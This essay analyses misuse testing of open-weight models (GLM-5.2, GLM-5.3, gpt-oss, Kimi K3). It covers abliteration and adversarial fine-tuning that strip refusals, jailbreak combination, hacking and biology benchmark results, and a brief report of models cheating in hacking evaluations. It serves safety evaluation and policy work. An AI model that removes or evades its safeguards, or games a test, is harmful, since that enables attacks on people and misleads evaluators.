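The refusals were blocking considerable hacking ability. In one test, models had to turn a known flaw in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into a complete working attack. According to Vonk, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 56. Five months earlier, Anthropic had decided not to release Mythos Preview to the general public because of its capabilities. CAISI gave GLM-5.3 a lower assessment, putting it about four months behind the best American models on hacking, but also called it the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far.

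Anthropic has a commercial interest in this finding, as Vonk points out. It sells access to closed models, and GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor. That is a reason to treat Anthropic's description of the model as lacking "meaningful safeguards" with caution, since Z.AI says it held back the weights for two weeks after the model's launch to finish safety testing and strengthen the protections. There is less reason to doubt that the refusals can be removed, because anyone with the hardware can repeat the experiment, and other people had put modified versions online within days of the release.

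### Whether newer models resist better

The older results would gradually stop mattering if developers were making refusals harder to remove. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) tested whether they are by removing refusals from newer models and their predecessors, in four main pairs, and measuring how many refusals remained. The table shows the difference in percentage points, and a positive number means that the newer model kept more of its refusals.

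| Model family | Methods that target specific internal patterns | A different abliteration method |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral Small | −1.2 | −0.7 |

Only the newer Qwen resisted both kinds of method better than its predecessor. The newer OLMo looks much more resistant in the first column, but that advantage disappears in the second, where the newer Gemma did considerably worse than its predecessor. An attacker can try both methods and keep whichever copy refuses less, so a developer that tested its model against only one could greatly overestimate how hard its refusals are to remove.

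The comparison also covers only abliteration. A model that keeps some refusals after abliteration may still lose them through adversarial fine-tuning, and a user who gets a refusal can rephrase the request. The gains for Qwen therefore make removing refusals harder but don't rule it out.

### Side effects of removal

People who distribute abliterated models often present them as the original minus its refusals. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, tested that claim on a task unrelated to harmful requests. Official Gemma and Qwen models and an abliterated copy of each predicted whether each of 60 Polish shares would rise or fall in the coming week. The four models made 21,600 predictions over 18 weeks of market data. The official models never refused the task, so any difference between an original and its copy had to be a side effect of abliteration.

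The abliterated copies were more optimistic than the originals, predicting a rise 12.2 percentage points more often for Gemma and 7.4 points more often for Qwen. Both copies also used fewer words of doubt when asked to criticise their own decisions. Stated confidence rose clearly in Qwen and fell very slightly in Gemma.

Abliteration barely reduced the models' ability to follow instructions. All four models always answered in the required format. The only noticeable loss was in Gemma. When asked to name an event that would change its prediction, the original gave a concrete price or level 95% of the time and the abliterated copy 85%.

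Fafuła chose share prices because they are nearly unpredictable over a week, which makes them a good way to detect a change in attitude. That unpredictability also meant none of the models had any skill at the task to lose, so the study can't show whether abliteration damages skill. It also covers only two fairly small models, whose copies came from the same source.

The side effects can lower or raise a model's risk rating. An overconfident model might lead an attacker into an expensive failure, or it might continue a hacking task where the original would have stopped. A developer can't tell which will happen from the original model's scores, so it has to test a modified copy.

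### How modified copies spread

The figures for GLM-5.3 describe what it takes to remove a model's refusals once. People who download a modified copy don't have to repeat that work, and they need no more machine learning skill than they would to run an ordinary open-weight model.

The publication Transformer reported on 11 November 2026 that Hugging Face had over 6,500 such copies in July. The number shows how routine the practice has become, but it is a poor measure of danger. Many of the copies will be of small models, and one modified copy of a model as capable as GLM-5.3 could matter more than thousands of modified copies of weak ones.

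Some copies may lose their refusals by accident. A company might fine-tune a model on its own harmless data, perhaps to answer customers' questions, and weaken the refusals without noticing. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* includes this case because the company could publish its version or offer it as a service, making the weakened model available to people who want to misuse it.

The copies are sometimes packaged incorrectly. In Fafuła's first run, the abliterated Gemma came with an outdated prompt-formatting file, which garbled the instructions before they reached the model. Fafuła discarded the results and reran the test with the official file. An evaluator who missed this kind of fault could mistake it for a loss of ability and rate the modified model too low, even though an attacker could fix it just by replacing the file.

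GLM-5.3's weights take up 141 files and won't run on a laptop, so few people have the hardware for it. Transformer also reports that a modified version went on sale around September 2026, within weeks of the release of the weights. If a seller runs the model on its own servers, customers can pay for access without having the hardware or expertise themselves.

A paid service restores some of the control that was lost when Z.AI published the weights. The seller can see what customers ask, keep records and close accounts, and the authorities may be able to shut the business down. But the seller's selling point is that its model doesn't refuse, so Z.AI can't count on it to monitor customers or close their accounts. Shutting the business down would also leave the downloadable copies available.

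## OpenAI's test of gpt-oss after adversarial fine-tuning

Amazon's tests of Nova Premier did not show what the model could have done without its refusals. OpenAI tested this for gpt-oss before publishing the weights on 5 August 2025. Its researchers modified the model as an attacker might, and the company rated both the modified versions and the one it planned to release. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiments, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) covers the release decision.

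Wallace and colleagues criticised earlier assessments by Google and Meta, which reported how often the published models refused unsafe requests. OpenAI ran its experiments on gpt-oss-120b, which has about 117 billion parameters and fits on a single data-centre processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. The hardware needed to run it is therefore a much smaller barrier to misuse than it is for Ergo or GLM-5.3.

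### The assumed attacker

The attacker in OpenAI's scenario understands machine learning, has good training software, can collect specialised data and can spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing time, but can't train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. An attacker who could would have little use for OpenAI's weights.

Expertise probably matters more than money in drawing that line. The final training run for gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million processor-hours, which would cost about $4.2 million at $2 an hour, the price implied by Anthropic's bill for abliterating GLM-5.3. That excludes failed experiments, data and salaries, but an attacker with the assumed seven-figure budget would not be far short of the computing cost.

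Wallace and colleagues gave their simulated attacker one advantage that few outsiders are likely to match, which was OpenAI's own reinforcement learning system, the one it uses to train its reasoning models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely.

The scenario leaves out better-funded groups, including ones that mean no harm. METR (2025), which reviewed the method for OpenAI, gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for its own research and then publishes the retrained version. Anyone could download it and build on it without a seven-figure budget of their own.

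### Removing refusals and adding skill

OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to stop it from refusing requests and to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

For the first, the researchers rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, and its refusal rate on them fell to near 0%. With a little tuning, they could do this without lowering its score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. An attacker who is good at training models therefore seems able to avoid the loss of quality that FAR.AI saw in its fine-tuned Llama models.

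For the second, OpenAI trained separate versions for biology and hacking. It trained the biology version to use a web browser, and on a mix of public and in-house biology material. It also trained this version to find mistakes in laboratory procedures, because the model was furthest behind human experts at this task in early experiments. It trained the hacking version on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, with access to a command line and a browser.

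OpenAI did not release either version. Wallace and colleagues also kept their published description general, to avoid giving attackers a recipe.

### The biology results

OpenAI used four main biology tests of its own:

- Gryphon Free Response asks for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. OpenAI built it with Gryphon Scientific, a company with experience of dangerous pathogens.
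- Tacit Knowledge has multiple-choice questions about practical know-how that people in the field rarely write down.
- ProtocolQA describes a published laboratory procedure with an error in it, along with the bad result, and asks how to fix it.
- TroubleshootingBench is similar but uses 52 procedures that scientists wrote up from their own laboratory work. They are not available online, so a model can't have memorised them.

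The scores in the table are percentages. The fully modified model had a browser and the extra biology training, and its refusals had been removed. The o3 column is for a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that also had a browser and didn't refuse.

| Test | Released model | Refusals removed only | Fully modified | o3 | Best rival open-weight model | Expert baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
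| Gryphon Free Response | 0.0 | 62.5 | 71.5 | 72.0 | 76.8 (Qwen3 Thinking) | About 20 |
| Tacit Knowledge | 68.0 | 67.0 | 75.7 | 76.9 | 74.6 (Kimi K2) | 80 |
| ProtocolQA | 26.5 | 22.5 | 28.2 | 39.2 | 23.8 (DeepSeek R1-0528) | 54 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 23.0 | 23.7 | 25.7 | 32.2 | 18.4 (DeepSeek R1-0528) | 36.4 |

The released model scored 0.0 on Gryphon Free Response, the test closest to weapons work, because it refused to answer. After the researchers removed its refusals, it scored more than three times the expert baseline. The browser and the extra training added only nine more points, so an attacker would get most of the improvement from removing the refusals, which is the easiest step. A developer that tested only the released version would have recorded no ability on this test.

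Removing refusals changed little on the other three tests, because the questions are harmless in themselves and the released model was already answering them. The full modification raised the Tacit Knowledge score by about eight points and the two troubleshooting scores by two or three. The model remained well below experts at working out why an experiment had failed, even after training aimed at exactly that skill.

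How the model compares with experts on Tacit Knowledge depends on the baseline. The 80% in the table is the score for the answers experts chose most often. An individual expert at the 80th percentile scored 63%, and every model OpenAI tested beat that.

The comparison with o3 mattered because OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its High threshold. The fully modified gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on the first two tests and clearly worse on the troubleshooting ones. Wallace and colleagues say the modified model scored one point higher than o3 on Tacit Knowledge, but o3 scores slightly higher in the table and in OpenAI's model card. Some of the tests have margins of error of several points, so a gap that small is little evidence that either model is better.

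SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran further tests with OpenAI. Four automated tests covered dangerous pathogens, molecular biology methods, virology troubleshooting and rare specialist knowledge. On average, the modified gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. SecureBio also set longer design tasks and had people probe the model manually. Overall, it found that the modified model was less reliable than o3 and gave answers with less depth, differences that short automated questions could easily miss.

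### The hacking results

Fine-tuning improved the model's hacking ability much less. OpenAI held back a set of professional-level capture-the-flag challenges for the final test and counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in twelve attempts. The fine-tuned model scored slightly higher than the original, though the difference could be due to chance, and three percentage points lower than o3.

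The five cyber ranges were harder. In these simulated networks, a model has to plan an attack and chain several steps together. Every model, including o3, scored 0% without help, even though OpenAI classed four of the five ranges as easy. Wallace and colleagues report some success with hints, but according to the model card, no model solved a scenario even then.

Removing refusals couldn't improve gpt-oss's results on the hacking tasks, because the original model had never refused any of them. Access to a browser also helped little, since the modified model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases and browsing helped it make progress in only 4%. Most of its failures came from wasting time on slow commands, misusing its tools, and giving up on promising approaches too early, and had little to do with security knowledge.

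Wallace and colleagues also tried having gpt-oss imitate a stronger model's successful attempts, and having it propose several next steps and pick the best. No method added more than four percentage points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching a copy of open-source code for flaws could make that many attempts, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

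The result is fairly convincing for the model as it stood in 2025, but the cyber ranges are less informative than they look. Every model scored zero on them, so they can't show whether fine-tuning brought gpt-oss close to completing an attack or left it as far away as before. The training data also contained no previously unknown flaws in real software, which are among the most valuable things an attacker could find.

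### The release decision

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the experiments and concluded that, even after adversarial fine-tuning, gpt-oss-120b did not reach High capability in either biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. OpenAI therefore did not have to argue that the model's refusals would remain intact after the weights were published.

OpenAI also argued that the release would add little to what people could already download. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues gave this comparison more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because OpenAI could not usefully intervene once the weights were public.

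This second argument depended heavily on timing. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, the strongest open-weight model available to SecureBio when it ran its tests, and the modified gpt-oss generally did better. During the work, Alibaba released Qwen3 Thinking and Moonshot released Kimi K2. OpenAI added both to its tests and found that they did about as well as the modified gpt-oss. If OpenAI had finished a few weeks earlier, it would have had a weaker case that the same model didn't advance the state of the art.

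On TroubleshootingBench, the modified model beat the best rival by about seven points, and the released version led by nearly five. Practical troubleshooting was the skill the models most lacked, so an improvement there could help an attacker more than a small gain on written questions. Both versions still scored far below the expert baseline, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability.

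OpenAI's researchers warned against relying only on comparisons with other models because of risk creep, in which small increases in risk add up across releases. The risk assessment therefore depends more on the finding that the modified model was below High, and that finding depends on how OpenAI defines High.

### What the outside reviewers changed

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method. They saw an early draft, unpublished details of the training data and results from a trial run on o4-mini, another OpenAI model. They also had an hour to question OpenAI's researchers. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent.

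Several of the changes made the test results harder to misread. OpenAI reported refusals separately from failures of ability, a distinction Amazon's hacking tests had blurred. It also fixed faults that had inflated ProtocolQA scores, added training data on laboratory errors, and introduced TroubleshootingBench, a benchmark that models couldn't pass from memory.

OpenAI turned down three of the urgent recommendations:

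- Reviewers wanted a "best of N" method on every test, in which the model makes several attempts and the best one counts. OpenAI had tried related methods on some tests and expected little more from repeating them everywhere. The small gains in the hacking experiments support that, at least for simple versions of the idea.
- They proposed dropping ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because no other test in its set gave the same information.
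- They asked how far an open-weight model could fill in the answers that a closed model refuses to give. OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refuse its mostly harmless test questions, so the comparison would reveal little about truly malicious tasks.

The last reply is reasonable as a comment on the tests, but it doesn't answer the reviewers' question. An attacker could use a stronger closed model for the innocent-looking parts of a project and gpt-oss only for the parts the closed model refuses, and testing each model separately doesn't measure what the two can do together.

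Keeping ProtocolQA mattered a lot because, as METR points out, it was the only one of OpenAI's four earlier biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the expert baseline. Whether OpenAI would rate a model as High therefore seemed to depend especially on this one set of 108 questions. Without it, OpenAI's main evidence that gpt-oss lacked an expert's practical skill would have been TroubleshootingBench, which was new.

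METR asked OpenAI to publish clear criteria for its High rating and to justify them. OpenAI answered that it makes a holistic judgement from test results, threat models, available safeguards and other evidence. When METR raised this again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, meaning thresholds fixed in advance. It didn't share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. Outsiders can see that the modified model scored below experts on two troubleshooting tests, but they can't check how far it was from the threshold for High.

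The review was also narrow, since OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days and METR didn't assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. METR says its conclusions didn't change, although OpenAI had it remove a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper. METR counted eight of its 17 recommendations as implemented, while OpenAI counted nine. The difference may be the request for clear criteria, which METR considered only partly met.

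### Gaps in the design

OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss but tested DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking without extra training. It also tested them mostly without a browser, though it used jailbreaks to get past their refusals. The comparison therefore understates what an attacker could do with these models. If one of them already matches the fine-tuned gpt-oss, it would probably score higher than gpt-oss after similar fine-tuning.

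The uneven comparison therefore strengthens OpenAI's claim that gpt-oss added little. It is less reassuring about open-weight models in 2025 overall, because nobody had measured the worst-case capability of those already available.

OpenAI's framework also tracks AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research. Wallace and colleagues left this out of the adversarial training because gpt-oss was far from High and had already trained on many software and research tasks. OpenAI did run its usual self-improvement tests. In one, where models try to reproduce code changes by the company's own engineers, the gpt-oss models scored two percentage points below o4-mini. The hacking results partly support the omission, since extra training on hacking did little for a model whose main problem was managing long tasks. But OpenAI assumed the same would hold for AI research without testing it.

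OpenAI tracks biological and chemical capability as a single category, but all five tests it lists for that category are about biology.

A more basic limit is that OpenAI's tests only indirectly measured what defines High, which is giving a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI asked models questions and compared their answers with those of experts. This is less direct than observing novices attempt laboratory work with and without the model. A model that falls short of an expert might still greatly help a novice.

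Better methods could also get higher performance from the model. Wallace and colleagues describe their training data as fairly small and their software as basic. They suggest that an attacker might do better with specialised hacking tools, several models working together, or software that splits a long task among several agents. The experiments give a well-supported estimate of what a strong attacker could do in mid-2025, but they can't rule out that a more inventive one would have achieved more.

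### Halving the biology data

OpenAI had also tried to limit what gpt-oss could learn in the first place by filtering out material related to weapons, especially hazardous biological knowledge, and using about half the usual amount of several biology datasets.

To check the effect of halving the biology-related training data, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, whose data had not been reduced. The two models had similar scores on general tests of science and mathematics. If the missing data had mattered, gpt-oss should have done worse than o4-mini in biology once both models had stopped refusing, but its biology scores were about what one would expect from its general ability.

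Wallace and colleagues concluded that reducing the data in this way does not easily make a model safer. They also saw some reason for hope, because if removing half the data did so little harm, an attacker might not gain much by restoring it. Elsewhere in the paper they are less sure, and say that restoring the documents removed by the weapons filter could give the model more dangerous knowledge than their own fine-tuning did.

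These two views are compatible, because reducing a dataset is different from removing a subject from it. Textbooks and papers repeat one another, so a model can learn most of a field from half of what people have written about it. A filter that takes out nearly everything on a narrow topic leaves much less to learn from. The essay *The Open-Weight Problem* describes the Deep Ignorance study, in which researchers removed text about biological risks before training models of 6.9 billion parameters. Those models did little better than chance on questions about the subject.

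The OpenAI comparison was also loosely controlled. The two finished models may have differed in many ways besides the biology data, whereas a proper experiment would train the same model twice and change only that data. The comparison is good evidence that halving the biology data is too weak a measure to rely on, but it provides little evidence about thorough filtering.

### Open models since August 2025

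OpenAI's rating applies to one model at one time, and the standard it used quickly became outdated. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025, the month gpt-oss came out, and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. By then OpenAI was planning as though each new model might reach High in cybersecurity, and Astra reached Critical less than a year later.

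Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on its general capability index.

In the summer of 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found a similar gap in hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On short tasks, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier, including OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. It also got about a third of the way through a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert around 20 hours. OpenAI used different cyber ranges and counted only completed attacks, so its scores aren't directly comparable with these. Still, GLM-5.2 made this progress without adversarial fine-tuning, on the kind of long attack that gpt-oss had been bad at sustaining.

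Wallace and colleagues had expected something like this, writing in 2025 that even small open-weight models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace. They added that developers would then need new ways to release models safely, such as making the weights resistant to harmful training.

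## Government misuse tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

Government evaluators usually test models that other organisations have built and already decided to release, whereas OpenAI tested a modified gpt-oss because it was about to publish the weights itself. CAISI assessed Z.AI's GLM-5.2 in July 2026 and, about two weeks later, Moonshot's Kimi K3 jointly with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Neither assessment includes results for a version with its refusals removed, although CAISI warned that people who run GLM-5.2 on their own machines can get round its safeguards.

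Z.AI published GLM-5.2's weights on 16 June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) came out on 8 July, too late to affect the release. It covers the model's capabilities, its safeguards against misuse and its resistance to agent hijacking. GLM-5.2 probably resisted hijacking better than other open-weight models did.

### Malicious requests and working exploits

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights from Hugging Face and ran the model on its own servers without adding classifiers or other system-level safeguards. Someone who downloads the model and uses it as published also runs it without these safeguards. For the misuse tests, the American models ran with their system-level safeguards on, as they do for ordinary customers.

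The cyber test used 30 requests for help with attacks, such as planning them, writing malicious code or evading common defences. CAISI gave every request a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, because many hacking tasks are also routine work for people who defend computer systems. It tested each model on the plain requests, then repeated them using whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on that model. AI graders decided whether each response fully complied. CAISI also measured how detailed each response was by the share of keywords relevant to the request that it contained. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests both with and without the jailbreak.

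CAISI ran a similar test with sensitive biology questions, which it keeps private. GLM-5.2 answered more of them than the American models, with and without a jailbreak, and gave more relevant detail. It answered fewer than the other Chinese models. CAISI scored compliance and detail but not accuracy, so a wrong answer could score as well as a correct one.

The last misuse test covered exploits, which are programs that turn a software flaw into an attack. CAISI took ten tasks from *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026). In each task, the model works as an agent and tries to build the most powerful exploit it can for a known flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. CAISI counted how many messages each model completed, up to a limit of 300, before it refused or a safeguard blocked it, and GLM-5.2 never refused.

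GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but worked on browser exploits without objection. CAISI attributes this to wording, since the exploit tasks don't sound malicious. A model that refused all such tasks would also refuse requests from honest researchers. Lee and Brumley report that Google pays a $10,000 bounty to the first person who submits a working exploit for one of these browser flaws.

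The 30 requests therefore measure how GLM-5.2 responds to attackers who announce their intentions, which few attackers need to do. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported in June that people had used very basic jailbreaks to get hacking help from the model. CAISI found that even the best public jailbreak seldom worked. Both findings can be true, because CAISI's requests stated a malicious purpose with every jailbreak, whereas a real user can claim a harmless one.

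### Why jailbroken answers had less detail

In both the cyber and biology tests, jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed. CAISI measures detail separately because a model may respond to a jailbreak without giving useful information.

CAISI doesn't explain the drop, but other researchers have studied the same effect. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) found widespread evidence that attacks that bypass a model's guardrails also make its answers less useful. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2026) tested Anthropic's models and found that more capable models lost less, and that the strongest attack caused almost no loss. One possible reason for the loss is that the model must handle an elaborate prompt and a difficult question at the same time.

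The way CAISI measured detail may also have contributed. A refusal that discusses the subject and offers advice on defence could contain more of the keywords than a short jailbroken answer.

An attacker who has the weights can avoid this loss by abliterating the model and then asking a plain question. Abliteration did little harm to answers in the Llama and GLM-5.3 tests, so the thin answers that CAISI got from a jailbroken GLM-5.2 are a poor guide to what an abliterated copy would produce.

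### A lower bound on misuse

CAISI describes its misuse results as a lower bound because it tested only what people can do with prompts. Anyone who has the weights can use the same prompts and also remove the refusals. Misuse is therefore at least as easy as CAISI found, and may be much easier.

How much removing refusals helps an attacker depends on the task. GLM-5.2 had already worked on all ten exploit tasks without refusing, so removing its refusals would not increase compliance there. It could increase compliance far more in the cyber test, where the model refused most requests. Abliteration removed most such refusals from GLM-5.3, a later model from the same company, and may well do the same to GLM-5.2, but CAISI didn't test this.

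The results may be too low even for people who use only prompts. CAISI reported the single most effective jailbreak for each model, but an attacker can try a different one whenever the first fails. Suppose that one jailbreak works on three of the 30 requests and another works on three different ones. Either jailbreak alone has a success rate of 10%, while an attacker who tries both gets answers to 20% of the requests. In general, for jailbreaks *j* and requests *i*,

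max over j of (average over i of x_ij) ≤ average over i of (max over j of x_ij)

where x_ij is 1 if jailbreak *j* works on request *i* and 0 if it doesn't. CAISI's figure corresponds to the left side, and a persistent attacker gets the right side.

CAISI also made each request in a single message. An attacker can hold a longer conversation, split a project into harmless-looking pieces or ask again. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused hacking tasks but then did them after a few more attempts.

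A company that wants to build a product on GLM-5.2 can still use CAISI's results, because they show how the published model will respond to the company's customers. The results also allow a fair comparison between unmodified open-weight models. But they can't justify a lower risk rating for the release itself, since the people most likely to cause serious harm are also the most likely to remove the model's refusals.

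### Capability scores with the refusals left on

CAISI tested capability separately from misuse, using versions of the American models with system-level safeguards off to reduce refusals and measure the most each model could do. Every model kept its model-level safeguards, including refusal training. The table gives the results on two hacking benchmarks. ExploitBench scores are the percentage of possible milestones a model reached, and CTF-Archive scores are the percentage of capture-the-flag challenges it solved.

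| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4 | 39.3 |
| Opus 4.8 | 38.1 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 | 70.5 |
| Mythos Preview | 57.2 | 65.6 |

CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out, and about as good as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, a closed model released in February 2026. To make that comparison, it combined results from several benchmarks using item response theory, a method from exam research that estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. CAISI gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

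p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

It then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the observed successes and failures. The formula has no separate term for willingness, so refusing a task the model could solve lowers its estimated ability just as a real failure would.

Refusals probably had little effect on GLM-5.2's hacking score. The model refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks on which CAISI counted refusals, and AISI reported that safeguards had hardly interfered with its tests of recent open-weight models. As with gpt-oss, removing refusals would do little to raise the score of a model that was already attempting the tasks.

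The score could be too low for other reasons. OpenAI had trained gpt-oss further on hacking, but CAISI didn't do the same with GLM-5.2. CAISI also limited each model to 300 messages per ExploitBench task. An attacker can allow more, and AISI has found that raising the limit on computing power changes how capable a model appears. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated open-weight models in its own tests because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

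GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, provides some evidence of how much further training can do. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.AI had the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments to make it better at finding flaws. In Z.AI's own tests in August, only two American models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored higher on ExploitBench. Z.AI has more expertise and computing power than most attackers, so this result is closer to an upper estimate of what an outsider could add. It still suggests that Z.AI's methods could have raised GLM-5.2's performance well above its July score.

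Tests can also overstate a model's ability when the model cheats, and AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all its evaluations of hacking capability. ExploitBench is less vulnerable to this than many tests because its grading software runs each exploit and checks what it does, instead of relying on the model's account.

The security company Irregular reached a similar ranking. Its *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) placed GLM-5.2 in the same range as GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, though with lower reliability. GLM-5.2 did well on short technical tasks but solved none of the scenarios that required a long chain of dependent steps. It often completed the early stages but failed to build on them. Earlier tests found the same weakness in gpt-oss.

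CAISI's results are much less conclusive in biology. GLM-5.2 scored close to the best American models on general science tests, but CAISI reported no test of how well it could help someone make a biological weapon. Removing refusals would matter most for the questions GLM-5.2 refused to answer, and those were in the misuse test, which didn't check accuracy. Testing a version without refusals and having experts mark its answers would have given a much better idea of the danger.

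### Kimi K3 before its weights came out

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) published a preliminary assessment of how well the model could hack. They ran only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted.

They used all 41 tasks in ExploitBench. Each task supplies a known flaw in V8 and the patch that fixes it, so the model doesn't have to discover anything. Lee and Brumley divide the work of turning the flaw into an attack into 16 milestones at five levels:

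1. The model's code reaches the faulty part of the program.
2. It triggers the flaw, for instance by causing a crash.
3. It gains some control over memory inside the sandbox, a barrier meant to contain such attacks.
4. It extends that control beyond the sandbox.
5. It takes over the program and, at the last milestone, runs code of the attacker's choice.

The last milestone is arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome because it lets an attacker hijack the target. A model that reaches every other milestone can still score well, so a high total score does not mean the model had any full successes.

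The second test was The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that AISI had also used to test GLM-5.2. The table gives averages for the leading American models.

| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Tasks with full code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

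Kimi K3's score of 32% corresponds to about five of the 16 milestones per flaw, which is the number in the two lowest levels combined. A model that usually triggers the flaw and rarely gets further would score about the same, although the average could also include a few attempts that got much further.

Kimi K3 differed most clearly from the leading models in full code execution. But when Lee and Brumley tested eight publicly available models two months earlier, in May, only GPT-5.5 achieved it, on one flaw and with the help of OpenAI's own coding tool. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the general public, achieved it on 18 of the 41 flaws.

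More concerning, Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps of the network attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directs it to and gives it network access. Mythos Preview, a restricted model, was the first to complete the attack, in April. According to AISI, it succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. About three months later, an open-weight model could also complete the attack, though less reliably.

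Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, but with so few attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be below 1% or above 40%. If the rate were 10% and attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 65% chance of at least one success in ten tries. Repeated attacks on the same company might alert its staff, but an attacker could try many companies once each. A low success rate is less reassuring when the attack is automated than when it takes an expert 20 hours.

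The simulation was easier to attack than a well-defended network. It had no defenders or defensive software, didn't penalise actions that would set off alarms, and contained a path its designers had built for the attacker to find. It also started with the attacker already inside the network, whereas a real attacker would first have to break in, with or without the model's help.

Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out the network attack. UK AISI and CAISI don't report separately testing it with openly malicious requests, the way CAISI tested GLM-5.2, so Kimi K3 may still refuse some of those. For hacking work without an openly malicious purpose, its safeguards seem to have made little difference to its measured capability.

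### Measured capability and capability the public can reach

The Kimi K3 assessment also ran the leading American models without their system-level safeguards, which are on when the public uses these models. The two government assessments therefore used different versions of the closed models for different purposes, and none of these versions matches what an attacker can make from published weights.

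| Situation | Closed American models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Refusal training on, system-level safeguards off | Refusal training on, no system-level safeguards |
| CAISI's misuse tests | Both on | Refusal training on, no system-level safeguards |
| Attack by a member of the public | Both on, and the company can ban the user | Both absent if the attacker removes the refusals |

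CAISI switched off the safeguards, which is a sensible way to find out which model is better at hacking. If it had left them on, an effective classifier would have blocked the answers and made even a capable model look incompetent. The resulting capability ranking shows roughly how far Chinese developers are behind American ones, and what a thief could do with a closed model's stolen weights.

Ranking the models by the capability available to the public might change their order. Suppose a closed model completes the network attack in seven of ten attempts with its safeguards off, which is about what the best publicly released models manage. If its safeguards then blocked 95% of attempts, regardless of how likely each was to succeed, users would succeed about 3.5% of the time, compared with 10% for Kimi K3. Kimi K3 would rank higher if the safeguards blocked more than about 86% of attempts.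 Safeguards couldn't put Kimi K3 ahead on full code execution in ExploitBench, because Kimi K3 never achieved it.

The main uncertainty is whether real safeguards are that effective. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes the hacking abilities measured in the American models as nearly impossible to reach through public interfaces. A test by the nonprofit SaferAI supports this. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish its hacking benchmark, while GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks. GLM-5.2 may therefore be more useful than the more capable Opus 4.7 to someone without special skill at jailbreaking.

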